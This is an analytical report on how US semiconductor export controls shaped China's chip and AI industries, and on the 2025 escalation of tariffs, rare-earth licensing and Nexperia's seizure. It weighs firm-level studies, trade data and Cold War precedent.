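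The size of these funds is weak evidence of the effect of US pressure, because officials were already planning the 2019 round before the ZTE ban. The funds' spending priorities are better evidence. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of today's export controls with those of the Cold War, reports that the latest round concentrates on lithography machines and chip-design software. Both are among the chokepoints that the United States and its allies have used against China.

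The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues the push for self-reliance. The Communist Party's proposals for it, published in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

The government has also told more organisations what to buy. In 2022 it instructed state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, as part of a campaign nicknamed "Delete A", for "Delete America". In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. A month later it reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new production lines had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The government has not published either order, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials enforce them.

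Guaranteed orders give a young chip industry experience as well as revenue. Chipmakers reduce their defect rates by making many chips, and engineers improve chipmaking machines by seeing how they fail in customers' plants. Subsidies alone had not given Chinese suppliers that experience.

### Turning down permitted Nvidia chips

In the summer of 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks, and the company denied that its chips contained backdoors. Officials then urged Chinese firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they told large internet companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

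The more powerful H200 met similar resistance in 2026. Beijing at first resisted requests from President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, then later let a few companies buy limited quantities, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The delay left Nvidia with unsold chips and a $400 million charge.

China's limits on chip imports push its internet companies to switch to Huawei sooner, even though the companies want Nvidia's products. A company that switches has to rewrite software and accept weaker performance, while much of the benefit goes to later customers, who get a better chip because earlier buyers paid for its development. Each company would therefore rather let others switch first, and easy access to Nvidia's products makes it easier to wait. The limits also protect the companies from another sudden change in American policy.

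These limits weaken the American argument for keeping China "addicted" to Nvidia, since that strategy works only if Beijing lets companies buy Nvidia's chips. They also show that by 2025 the Chinese government would pursue self-reliance even when Washington relaxed a control, though it might not have gone so far without the earlier controls. The government chose a quota over a ban, which suggests that Chinese chips could not yet do everything China's AI companies needed.

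### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Defenders of the controls argue that Beijing had already decided to replace American chips, and that the restrictions made doing so slower and more expensive. Kilcrease makes roughly this argument in response to the advances by Huawei and DeepSeek.

Critics reply that the government had failed to win private customers over to its ambitions until Washington made the supply of American parts unreliable. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more united and urgent effort to replace it. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the policy handed the Chinese market to Huawei, though his company would profit if it changed.

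Part of the disagreement is about what "speeding up" means. The controls could increase Huawei's sales and still leave Chinese AI developers with less computing power than they would have had. On the narrower question of why Chinese firms invested in domestic technology, the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | If Beijing's own plans drove the change | If US controls drove it |
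|---|---|---|
| Timing | A steady rise that began before the controls | A jump after each new control |
| Similar firms compared | Little difference between firms that lost US supplies and firms that kept them | More research by firms that lost US supplies, and by their Chinese suppliers |
| Ownership | State-owned firms respond most | Private firms respond most |

### Evidence from firms, patents and trade

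The best comparison comes from a 2007 US rule that required licences for certain dual-use exports to China if they might serve a military purpose. The Commerce Department's draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories.

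The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers replaced only part of the loss. Compared with the other group, the affected firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products, but not significantly more on other subjects. Among the importers, the increase came mainly from firms not owned by the state.

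These results match the critics' predictions on firms and ownership. Made in China 2025 cannot explain them, because the data on firms end in 2013, two years before the plan appeared. One reason for caution is that the firms importing the 18 spared products may have been different from the start, since officials spared those products partly because they were less useful to the military or easier to buy elsewhere. Another is that the restricted goods were probably easier to replace than a modern lithography machine. Patent applications also don't show that firms developed working products.

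*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Entity List, found contrary evidence. It matched blacklisted Chinese firms with unlisted firms in the same sectors with similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one. The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. The decline was smaller for firms with the largest stocks of good patents.

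The two studies may disagree because they examine different losses. Losing an imported part gives a firm a reason to invent a substitute, while losing American research partners makes it worse at inventing. Time may also matter, because most of the listings took effect in 2018 or later and Cao and colleagues could follow those firms for only a few years, whereas the response that Liu and colleagues found kept growing. The studies agree about suppliers, as Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that provide technology to the blacklisted firms' fields.

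Executives describe the same response in meetings with investors. Clayton and colleagues used a language model to read several hundred thousand records of such meetings, including about 220,000 from firms listed in mainland China. Whenever a company mentioned export controls, the model recorded whether it was raising or cutting its research spending as a result. In these records, the net increase in research and domestic investment was almost entirely in the countries that the controls targeted. In one typical case from 2023, the Chinese instrument maker Rigol told investors that a foreign "technological blockade" made more research necessary. Firms facing tariffs mostly reported changing their prices instead.

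This evidence covers the recent chip controls, which the patent studies mostly do not. But Chinese executives have a strong incentive to tell investors and the government that their companies are working on domestic technology. The study also has no comparison group of similar firms that were not subject to the controls.

Defenders of the US controls have the stronger argument about timing. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to earlier research papers from around the world. In 2000, 1% of the matches led to papers from China and 32% to papers from the United States. By 2025, the Chinese share had risen to 26% and the American share had fallen to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, after two decades of steady change and a year before the sweeping chip controls. Chinese patents in semiconductors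 and AI now draw more on Chinese than on American science, though the United States still has a small lead in high-performance computing.

A shared phrase does not prove that an inventor read a particular paper. More importantly, the chip controls mainly restrict machines and components, and a country can produce excellent research on chips without being able to manufacture the best ones. The study is better evidence against restricting scientific exchange than against restricting lithography machines.

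Han, Jiang and Mei date the start of this trend to around 2009, when China's dependence on US technology peaked. They also find that Chinese firms in sectors that have separated further from the United States file more patents, but their profits, productivity and market values fall. Replacing a foreign product takes research effort that the firm could have put into something new.

Trade data show that China's expansion still depends heavily on foreign machines. Bonnet and colleagues tracked monthly exports of chips and chipmaking equipment from 2017 to August 2024, comparing products under US control with similar trade that was not. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Other suppliers' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Bonnet and colleagues interpret this as Chinese firms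 turning to other sellers to carry out existing industrial plans. Some of the purchases were stockpiling, because Chinese chipmakers expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow Washington with their own controls.

American companies have retreated from the restricted fields in China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that their patent applications there fell by 12% to 40% in these fields compared with others. Companies usually seek patents where they expect to sell, so the retreat probably leaves Chinese competitors with more of the market.

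The controls probably changed what private firms buy and what their suppliers work on, as critics argue. But defenders are right that the Chinese government was pursuing self-reliance before the controls, and that Chinese substitutes cost more and perform worse. The claim that the controls have left China stronger overall remains a guess, because nobody can observe the Chinese chip industry that would exist without them.

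### DeepSeek and China's open AI models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, although the company had trained it on fewer and weaker chips. Nvidia's market value fell by $600 billion in a day, and many commentators said the export controls had failed.

R1 was weaker evidence of Chinese self-reliance than it seemed, because DeepSeek had depended on Nvidia's H800 chip. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay just within the export limits of October 2022, and the United States did not restrict it until a year later. R1 therefore showed that Chinese engineers could do a great deal with chips that a loophole had let through, but not that they could manage without Nvidia. Scarcity may have pushed them to write more efficient software, but American developers could copy those methods and run them on better hardware.

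DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is better evidence about self-reliance. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access so that the model would run well on its Ascend chips, and did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent offered the model to their cloud customers within hours, and demand for Huawei's chips rose. Developers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the software that most of them use to program its chips. Each leading model that works well without CUDA makes it easier for other companies to switch away from Nvidia.

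Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run the finished models. But DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which are meant for training, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Most leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and adapt them. To study whether American restrictions encouraged this, Jin and colleagues counted forks, copies of a software project that programmers make in order to change it, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese language-model projects gained an extra 0.143 forks a week each, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The rise was steepest around export controls that directly limited access to computing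 power. After 2022 Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into methods that save computing power.

The difference is large in relative terms but amounts to about one more copy per project every eight weeks. The study cannot establish cause, because a popular new model released in the same weeks would produce a similar rise. Jin and colleagues make a reasonable case that the controls added to the appeal of models that the US government cannot switch off, but the controls did not start the move to open software, which Chinese policy had favoured since at least 2015.

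### Chinese chips and AI models in late 2026

Chinese companies now supply most of the country's AI chips, though estimates of their share vary widely. The research firm TrendForce expects them to take nearly 80% of the Chinese market for AI servers in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast of nearly 90% for high-end AI processors alone, up from 45% in 2025. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reports that another research firm, IDC, put Nvidia's share of chips shipped in the first half of 2026 at 34% and Huawei's at 28%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that his company's share was zero. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it had counted, or whether they included smuggled ones.

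China can still be short of chips even as its chipmakers gain market share. By IDC's figures, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips to China than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Other Chinese firms made up the rest of the shortfall, but total shipments grew by only about 5% while the industry's demand for computing power is rising fast. Many of the new chips are also weaker than the ones they replaced.

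SMIC makes Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, and Huawei hoped to produce about 750,000 of them in 2026. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet ones and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error. In late 2025 SMIC was also making advanced chips for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, and only about 20% of them worked, according to ServerNews' *Cambricon Technologies утроит выпуск ИИ-чипов, чтобы заместить ускорители NVIDIA в Китае*. TSMC managed at least 60% on a much more advanced process, so SMIC has to make about three times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

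Earlier sales figures overstated what Chinese factories could make. In 2024, Huawei used shell companies to get around the US ban and have TSMC make an estimated 3 million processor dies. That was enough for about 1.5 million of its Ascend 910C chips, more than all the AI chips Huawei sold in 2025. SMIC has since taken over much of the production of these dies and plans to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years.

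Huawei's own plans imply that its chips will stay behind Nvidia's for years. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, should perform 7.2 quadrillion calculations a second in a format common in AI, against 17.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, a chip about three years older. Inc. Russia notes that the Ascend should read data from memory almost 75% faster, which matters a lot when running a finished model. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them together. It says it has installed more than 1,000 of these "super-nodes" built from the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The method works, but it takes more chips and electricity to get the same result.

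Memory may now be a tighter limit than processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States stopped foreign makers from selling to China in December 2024. No Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), although the country's largest memory maker, CXMT, is reportedly making trial batches. Huawei says it designs its own but does not say who manufactures it. Some Chinese firms have bought foreign memory on the grey market at higher prices. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports that the shortage helped push up Chinese AI chip prices by 20% to 50% within two months.

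Lithography will take longer to solve. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei is building its own research centre for chipmaking equipment and has hired former employees of ASML and its American competitors. Until such efforts succeed, China's most advanced factories will depend on deep-ultraviolet machines.

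Chinese companies also get computing power from rented data centres abroad and smuggled chips, which figures for domestic chips don't count. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that the rented data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The forecast predates the American rule of November 2026 on chips in overseas data centres. If the US enforces the rule strictly, Chinese developers could lose much of that supply before domestic factories can replace it.

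Chinese AI models are closer to their American rivals than Chinese chips are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that China's best models had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, and the gap is still a matter of months. The real gap is probably wider, because American companies have not released some of their strongest models. Chinese developers can stay close with worse hardware because they learn from published research, save computing power and still use many Nvidia chips. A shortage of computing power may hurt them more when they serve many users or run the experiments that lead to new methods.

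### The Cold War embargo

The United States has tried to keep advanced technology from a rival superpower before. From 1949 to 1994 it did so through CoCom, a committee in which it agreed with most of its NATO allies and Japan on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The members met regularly in Paris, but their rules never became a treaty.

The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology anyway. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom's members approved thousands of exceptions a year for their own exporters, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology. In the best-known breach, the Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviets milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. The Pentagon calculated that theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6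 years a decade later.

CoCom probably slowed the Soviet military. A Pentagon official responsible for the controls estimated in 1978 that they accounted for two to five years of the American lead in electronics, though he had an interest in saying so. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy did more damage than the embargo. Factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they installed new technology. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to something better.

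Unlike Soviet enterprises, Chinese companies compete for customers at home and abroad, and they have already turned foreign technology into world-leading industries in solar panels and batteries. An embargo that shuts out American suppliers gives Chinese firms a large market to compete for, whereas Soviet managers gained little from replacing foreign suppliers. America's allies also trade much more with China than they did with the Soviet bloc, which accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. No standing committee coordinates today's controls, so Chinese firms have been able to stockpile in the months between an American announcement and an allied one.

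Supporters of the controls can take some comfort from the comparison with the Soviet Union, because China's commercial success was built partly on foreign machines, and few Soviet industries had a single supplier as hard to replace as ASML. *Hard Then, Harder Now* goes further than its evidence when it suggests that the controls may be making China technologically stronger. Most of its examples date from 2025 or earlier, and they show Chinese firms coping with the controls rather than benefiting from them.

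### The effect on American leverage

China's recent diplomacy suggests that its homegrown chips have begun to weaken US leverage. At AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to an easing of US export controls, according to former Biden officials. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI risks, and the US trade representative said that the controls had not come up in the AI talks beforehand. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said that the biggest change was China's growing confidence in its own chips, according to a South China Morning Post article republished by The Korea Times.

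The silence may have other explanations. Washington had said it would not negotiate over controls related to national security, so Beijing had little to gain by asking. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, adds that neither government wants its public to see anything resembling a concession.

The United States still has leverage, but it has moved from finished AI chips, which Beijing itself now rations, to the chipmaking machines and memory that Chinese factories cannot yet replace. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of the deep-ultraviolet machines on which SMIC relies. Triolo expects China to respond to any new controls of this kind by tightening its own on rare earths.

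## Chinese retaliation and the escalation of 2025

When the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the Chinese government had no comparable way to punish an American company. It could raise tariffs, but China imported less from the United States than it exported there, so it had fewer goods to tax. In 2025, delays in Chinese export licences stopped production lines in North America, Europe and Japan, and the US government withdrew several of its own controls to speed up the licences.

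### Instruments modelled on American ones

China's commerce ministry announced an Unreliable Entity List two weeks after the Huawei decision. *China's New Economic Weapons* (Medeiros and Polk, 2025) counts the Huawei decision as the first of four events that pushed China to build new instruments. The others were American and European measures over Hong Kong and Xinjiang in 2020–21, the Western sanctions on Russia in 2022, and the US chip controls of October 2022.

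*Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), issued by China's Ministry of Commerce, lets officials bar a listed company from trading with China or investing there, fine it and keep its staff out of the country. The US Entity List, by contrast, limits what a foreign organisation can buy. Chinese officials can list a company for breaking off normal business with a Chinese firm, so a supplier that stops selling to Huawei to comply with US law risks punishment in China. Officials may set a deadline for a listed company to correct its conduct, and must remove the company from the list if it meets the deadline and undoes the consequences.

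Chinese officials used the list cautiously at first. The first two companies listed, in February 2023, were Lockheed Martin and a missile-making unit of Raytheon. Both had sold arms to Taiwan, but neither did business in mainland China. By March 2025 the ministry had made 38 listings, and Medeiros and Polk find that 95% of them targeted American firms involved in arms sales to Taiwan.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) proved far more useful. One article makes people outside China liable for breaking its export rules, and another allows countermeasures against any country that abuses export controls to China's detriment. CSIS describes the law as modelled heavily on the American system, but drafting began before the trade war. NPC Observer's legislative history, *Export Control Law of the People's Republic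 of China*, shows that the government put a draft out for public comment in June 2017, a year before the first Section 301 tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020) adds that Chinese leaders had long wanted to bring several ministries' powers under one law.

Legislators passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 much faster, after two readings instead of the usual three, as Akin Gump's *The New PRC Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* recounts. In the months before, China had sanctioned at least 61 people and 10 organisations, many of them European critics of its policies in Xinjiang, without a legal basis. The new law provided that basis and lets the government freeze assets, refuse visas and block transactions. Clifford Chance's *China Introduces Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2021) compares the law's list of targets to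 the US Treasury's sanctions list.

Some of China's most expensive retaliation needed no new law. In July 2018 the US chip designer Qualcomm abandoned a $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because China's competition regulator had let the final deadline pass without a decision, which left Qualcomm with no ruling to appeal. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, notes that eight other regulators had approved the deal and that Qualcomm had to pay NXP $2 billion.

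### From mineral licences to the ban of December 2024

In July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. DW's *US heightens charm offensive as China announces export curbs* (2023) interpreted this as retaliation for the US chip controls of October 2022. Technology analyst Paul Triolo told the South China Morning Post that Beijing almost certainly hoped to trade the licensing rules for looser chip controls (*China curbs a 'potential bargaining chip' to counter US-led semiconductor ban*). Former vice commerce minister Wei Jianguo called the rules "just a start" if pressure on China continued, according to Daily Sabah's *Chipmaking export curbs are just a start, China adviser warns*.

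*Jake Sullivan calls China's limits on chip metals a 'self-defeating' move* (Czuczka, 2023) reports that Sullivan, the White House national security adviser, expected China's export licences to push other countries to find new suppliers. The licences failed as a warning, since the United States tightened its chip controls again that October. China then added graphite to its own controls in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024. Sullivan was right that the licences gave countries a reason to find other suppliers, but he was too hopeful about how quickly they would do so, since American industry still depended on Chinese minerals in 2025.

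On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List (S&P Global, 2025). The next day China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46*, 2024). Trivium China wrote in *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US* (2024) that China had "taken off the gloves". China's earlier rules had required licences for all destinations and had usually given about a month's notice. The ban applied only to the United States and took effect at once, and China threatened anyone abroad who passed the materials on to American buyers.

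The ban didn't deter Washington from issuing new limits on AI chip exports in January 2025. Antimony also reached American buyers despite the ban. Reuters reported in July that unusually large amounts were arriving through Thailand and Mexico.

China used its new instruments more broadly than many observers had expected. In January, The Diplomat's *Symbolic No More* (2025) forecast that their use would remain "targeted and defensive", because China relied on American capital, technology and customers. Within three months, China was requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country.

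### Tariffs from February to April 2025

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14195* (2025) imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods from 4 February to make China act against the trade in fentanyl and its ingredients. China retaliated the same day with tariffs on American energy and machinery, and with export licensing for five minerals, including tungsten. It also reopened an antitrust case against Google and added the American clothing group PVH and the American gene-sequencing machine maker Illumina to its Unreliable Entity List.

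A month later the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14228* (2025) doubled the tariff to 20%, on the grounds that China had not done enough about fentanyl. China then imposed tariffs on American farm goods. Both rounds of Chinese tariffs took effect six days after they were announced, and Medeiros and Polk think China left these gaps in case there was room to negotiate. If so, China was too optimistic, and so was the United States if it expected a 10% tariff to bring quick cooperation on fentanyl.

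On 2 April Trump announced a tariff of 10% on imports from almost every country, with higher rates for many of them (Buehrer and Forman 2026, *Economic Power, Industrial Readiness, and Deterrence*). China's rate was 34%, in addition to the fentanyl tariff. The table shows what followed. It excludes tariffs from Trump's first term and, from April on, China's narrower tariffs of February and March.

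| Announced in 2025 | US tariff on most Chinese goods | Chinese tariff on US goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 February | 10% | 10–15% on energy and some machinery |
| 3–4 March | 20% | 10–15% on farm goods |
| 2–4 April | 54% | 34% on all goods |
| 8–9 April | 104% | 84% |
| 9–11 April | 145% | 125% |
| 12 May, after talks in Geneva | 30% | 10% |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 8 April that China was "playing with a pair of twos" because it sold about five times as much to the United States as it bought. This usual argument from dependence was correct about trade as a whole, but it left out the few Chinese inputs that American factories could not replace.

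On 4 April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, along with their alloys, oxides and many of the magnets containing them. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* lists the seven as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. By the time its tariff on American goods reached 125%, China had also put 28 American companies on its export control list and 17 on its Unreliable Entity List, according to Luck and Gray's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*.

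On 11 April the Chinese government said it would ignore any further American tariff increases, because US goods could no longer sell in China at the existing rates. It evidently expected, correctly, that Washington would also find the situation intolerable. That night the United States exempted smartphones and computers from the new tariffs. China quietly exempted some medicines, aircraft parts and other goods it needed. Trump had said he was waiting for Xi Jinping to call, but the first call after the April tariffs that both governments confirmed was on 5 June.

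### Geneva, London and the dispute over licences

In Geneva on 10 and 11 May, the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points each. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. American negotiators expected rare earth shipments to resume. But the licensing rule covered every country, so Chinese officials could argue that it was not aimed at the United States. They suspended many of the measures that named American companies but kept the licensing rule.

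China had a grievance of its own, because on 13 May the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules. The department regarded this as guidance on existing law, while China's commerce ministry said it undermined the Geneva agreement. CSIS reports that China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely. Chinese customs data show that some exports continued, with rare-earth magnet exports in May about 74% lower than a year earlier. Delays had already begun in April, so the Huawei warning can explain only part of the fall.

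On 30 May Trump accused China of having "totally violated" the agreement. By then the Commerce Department had started sending letters to individual companies, telling them they now needed licences to sell chip-design software or ethane to China. The department also suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment, including engine parts for the C919, the airliner China hopes will compete with Boeing and Airbus.

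American officials expected this to restore the supply of magnets, and to some extent it did. After talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to issue more licences and the United States lifted its new restrictions. China's magnet exports more than doubled from May to June. But China kept the licensing system and, according to The Wall Street Journal, limited the new licences for American manufacturers to six months, so it could tighten supplies again. China's competition regulator had also held up the merger of Synopsys and Ansys, two American makers of engineering software. Kumar notes that it approved the merger only after Washington had eased the software restrictions.

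The London deal left another misunderstanding unresolved. CSIS believes the United States had at least implicitly promised to issue no new export controls on China. Neither government published such a promise, so American officials could treat later measures as routine enforcement while Chinese officials treated them as a breach.

### The affiliates rule and China's worldwide rare-earth rules

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule, which it presented as closing a loophole for subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The US Treasury had applied a similar ownership test to its financial sanctions for years. Beijing saw the rule very differently, because it restricted thousands of companies overnight, two weeks after apparently successful trade talks in Madrid and ten days after a call between Trump and Xi.

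China responded on 9 October with its broadest controls so far. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for certain goods made outside China and shipped between other countries. The rule applied to magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films. A company needed a licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value, such as $10 of dysprosium in a $10,000 motor part. A separate clause covered items made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology.

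Several provisions closely resembled American rules:

- The ministry would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, and for companies at least half owned by firms on its own blacklists.
- It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, close to the threshold in the US controls of October 2022.
- It would also decide case by case on exports for AI research with potential military uses.

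The 0.1% threshold was much stricter than the usual American one. The United States generally claims authority over a foreign product sold to China only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, although the foreign direct product rule has no minimum.

Other notices that day required export licences for five more rare earths and equipment for processing them, and added 14 organisations to the Unreliable Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. One of the 14 was TechInsights, a Canadian research firm known for taking apart Huawei's chips. Mayer Brown (2025) lists further controls on lithium batteries, cathode materials and equipment for making graphite anodes. ASML was preparing for disruption and asking the Dutch and US governments about alternatives, according to a person familiar with the matter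 cited in Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths*.

American officials seem not to have expected a response on this scale. *China's Long Economic War* (Liu 2025) includes it in a series of Chinese moves that surprised Washington's hawks, starting with the mineral ban of December 2024. On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November and export controls on "any and all critical software". He also questioned whether he should still meet Xi. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% that day.

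It is less clear whether China had misjudged Trump. Its rare-earth rules alarmed governments in Europe and Asia that had no part in the dispute, and on 20 October the United States and Australia announced an $8.5 billion programme of critical-minerals projects. But Trump softened his tone within two days of threatening a 100% tariff. The tariff and most of the Chinese rules were also due to take effect only after the two leaders' planned meeting at the end of October, which gave both sides time to back down. When negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, Bessent said that the tariff was effectively off the table and that he expected China to postpone its rules.

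### Factories without magnets and chips

The rare-earth licensing requirement disrupted carmakers first. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. In early June the European parts makers' association CLEPA said that several of its members' production lines had shut down and that China had approved only about a quarter of licence applications made since April.

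The tariffs hurt Chinese exporters and American farmers more. China's exports to the United States in May were 34.5% lower than a year earlier, although its total exports grew because it sold more elsewhere. Liu notes that China stopped buying American soybeans in May, and in September it imported none for the first time in nearly seven years.

American chip and technology companies also lost sales because their own government was slow to process licenses. In a March 2026 CSIS survey, 56% reported that officials took more than 180 days on average to review an application, and 54% said they had lost business because of the delays. The survey relies on companies' own accounts, and they have an interest in faster approvals.

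The most unexpected shortage began at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. Many cost only a few cents, but a car contains hundreds of them. The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the affiliates rule automatically extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

On 30 September, the day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The Dutch economy minister said the government had acted because of mismanagement and the danger that know-how would leave Europe, and denied that Washington had pressured it. Court records show that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably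 have to replace Zhang to get an exemption from the American restrictions.

China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting on 4 October. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe, but its factory in Dongguan, in southern China, cut and packaged about 70% of its finished chips. Carmakers could buy similar parts elsewhere, but they needed months to test and approve them. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico on 28 October and cut output in the United States and Canada. A US rule about Chinese subsidiaries had contributed to a shortage at North American car plants that none of the three governments (US, Chinese and Dutch) appears to have wanted. China began allowing exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the company's Dutch and Chinese operations were still in dispute.

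### Misread intentions or a stronger hand

One explanation of the escalation is a security dilemma, in which each side takes steps it considers defensive, the other sees them as a threat, and both end up less secure. Another is that China had gained leverage it lacked in 2018 and decided to use it. The difference matters for policy because better communication could reduce misunderstandings but would not reduce American dependence on Chinese magnets.

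The timing of China's measures supports the idea of a security dilemma. Luck and Gray examined four cases between August 2020 and February 2025 and found that China imposed its export controls in response to American measures, often within days. The December 2024 mineral ban came one day after new US chip controls, the April 2025 licensing requirements came two days after the tariff announcement, and the worldwide rules came ten days after the affiliates rule. The Huawei warning and the affiliates rule also seem to have caused real misunderstandings, since American officials thought they were enforcing existing policy.

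This explanation fits the tariffs poorly. Trump imposed them openly to pressure China, so Chinese officials could see them as hostile without misreading anything.

Beijing presented its rare earth controls as both self-defence and ordinary regulation. The commerce ministry said in October that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, and that the new rules would stop this. Its spokesperson described the scope as limited and promised easier licensing for some exports, according to CLS Fintech's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). Three days later the ministry added that the controls were not a ban, that it would approve civilian sales and that Washington had caused the tension by issuing one restriction after another since the Madrid talks. Chinese officials had long described such measures this way. The Diplomat's *China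 Passes New Law on Countering Foreign Sanctions* (2021) observed that legislators had framed the 2021 law as entirely defensive.

Bargaining was probably at least as important a motive for the rules as concern about military diversion, though that concern is plausible. The ministry had known for years that weapons makers use these magnets, and it suspended the rules within a month as part of the Busan truce.

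The best evidence that China had more leverage in 2025 is the change in its responses over time. The US chip controls of October 2022 probably hurt China more than the affiliates rule did, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called them part of a policy of containment. Yet China waited nine months to respond, and then required licences to export two metals. In 2025, it responded to the affiliates rule within ten days by claiming authority over goods made anywhere in the world. Chinese officials saw both American measures as hostile, so a difference in perception cannot explain the difference in response.

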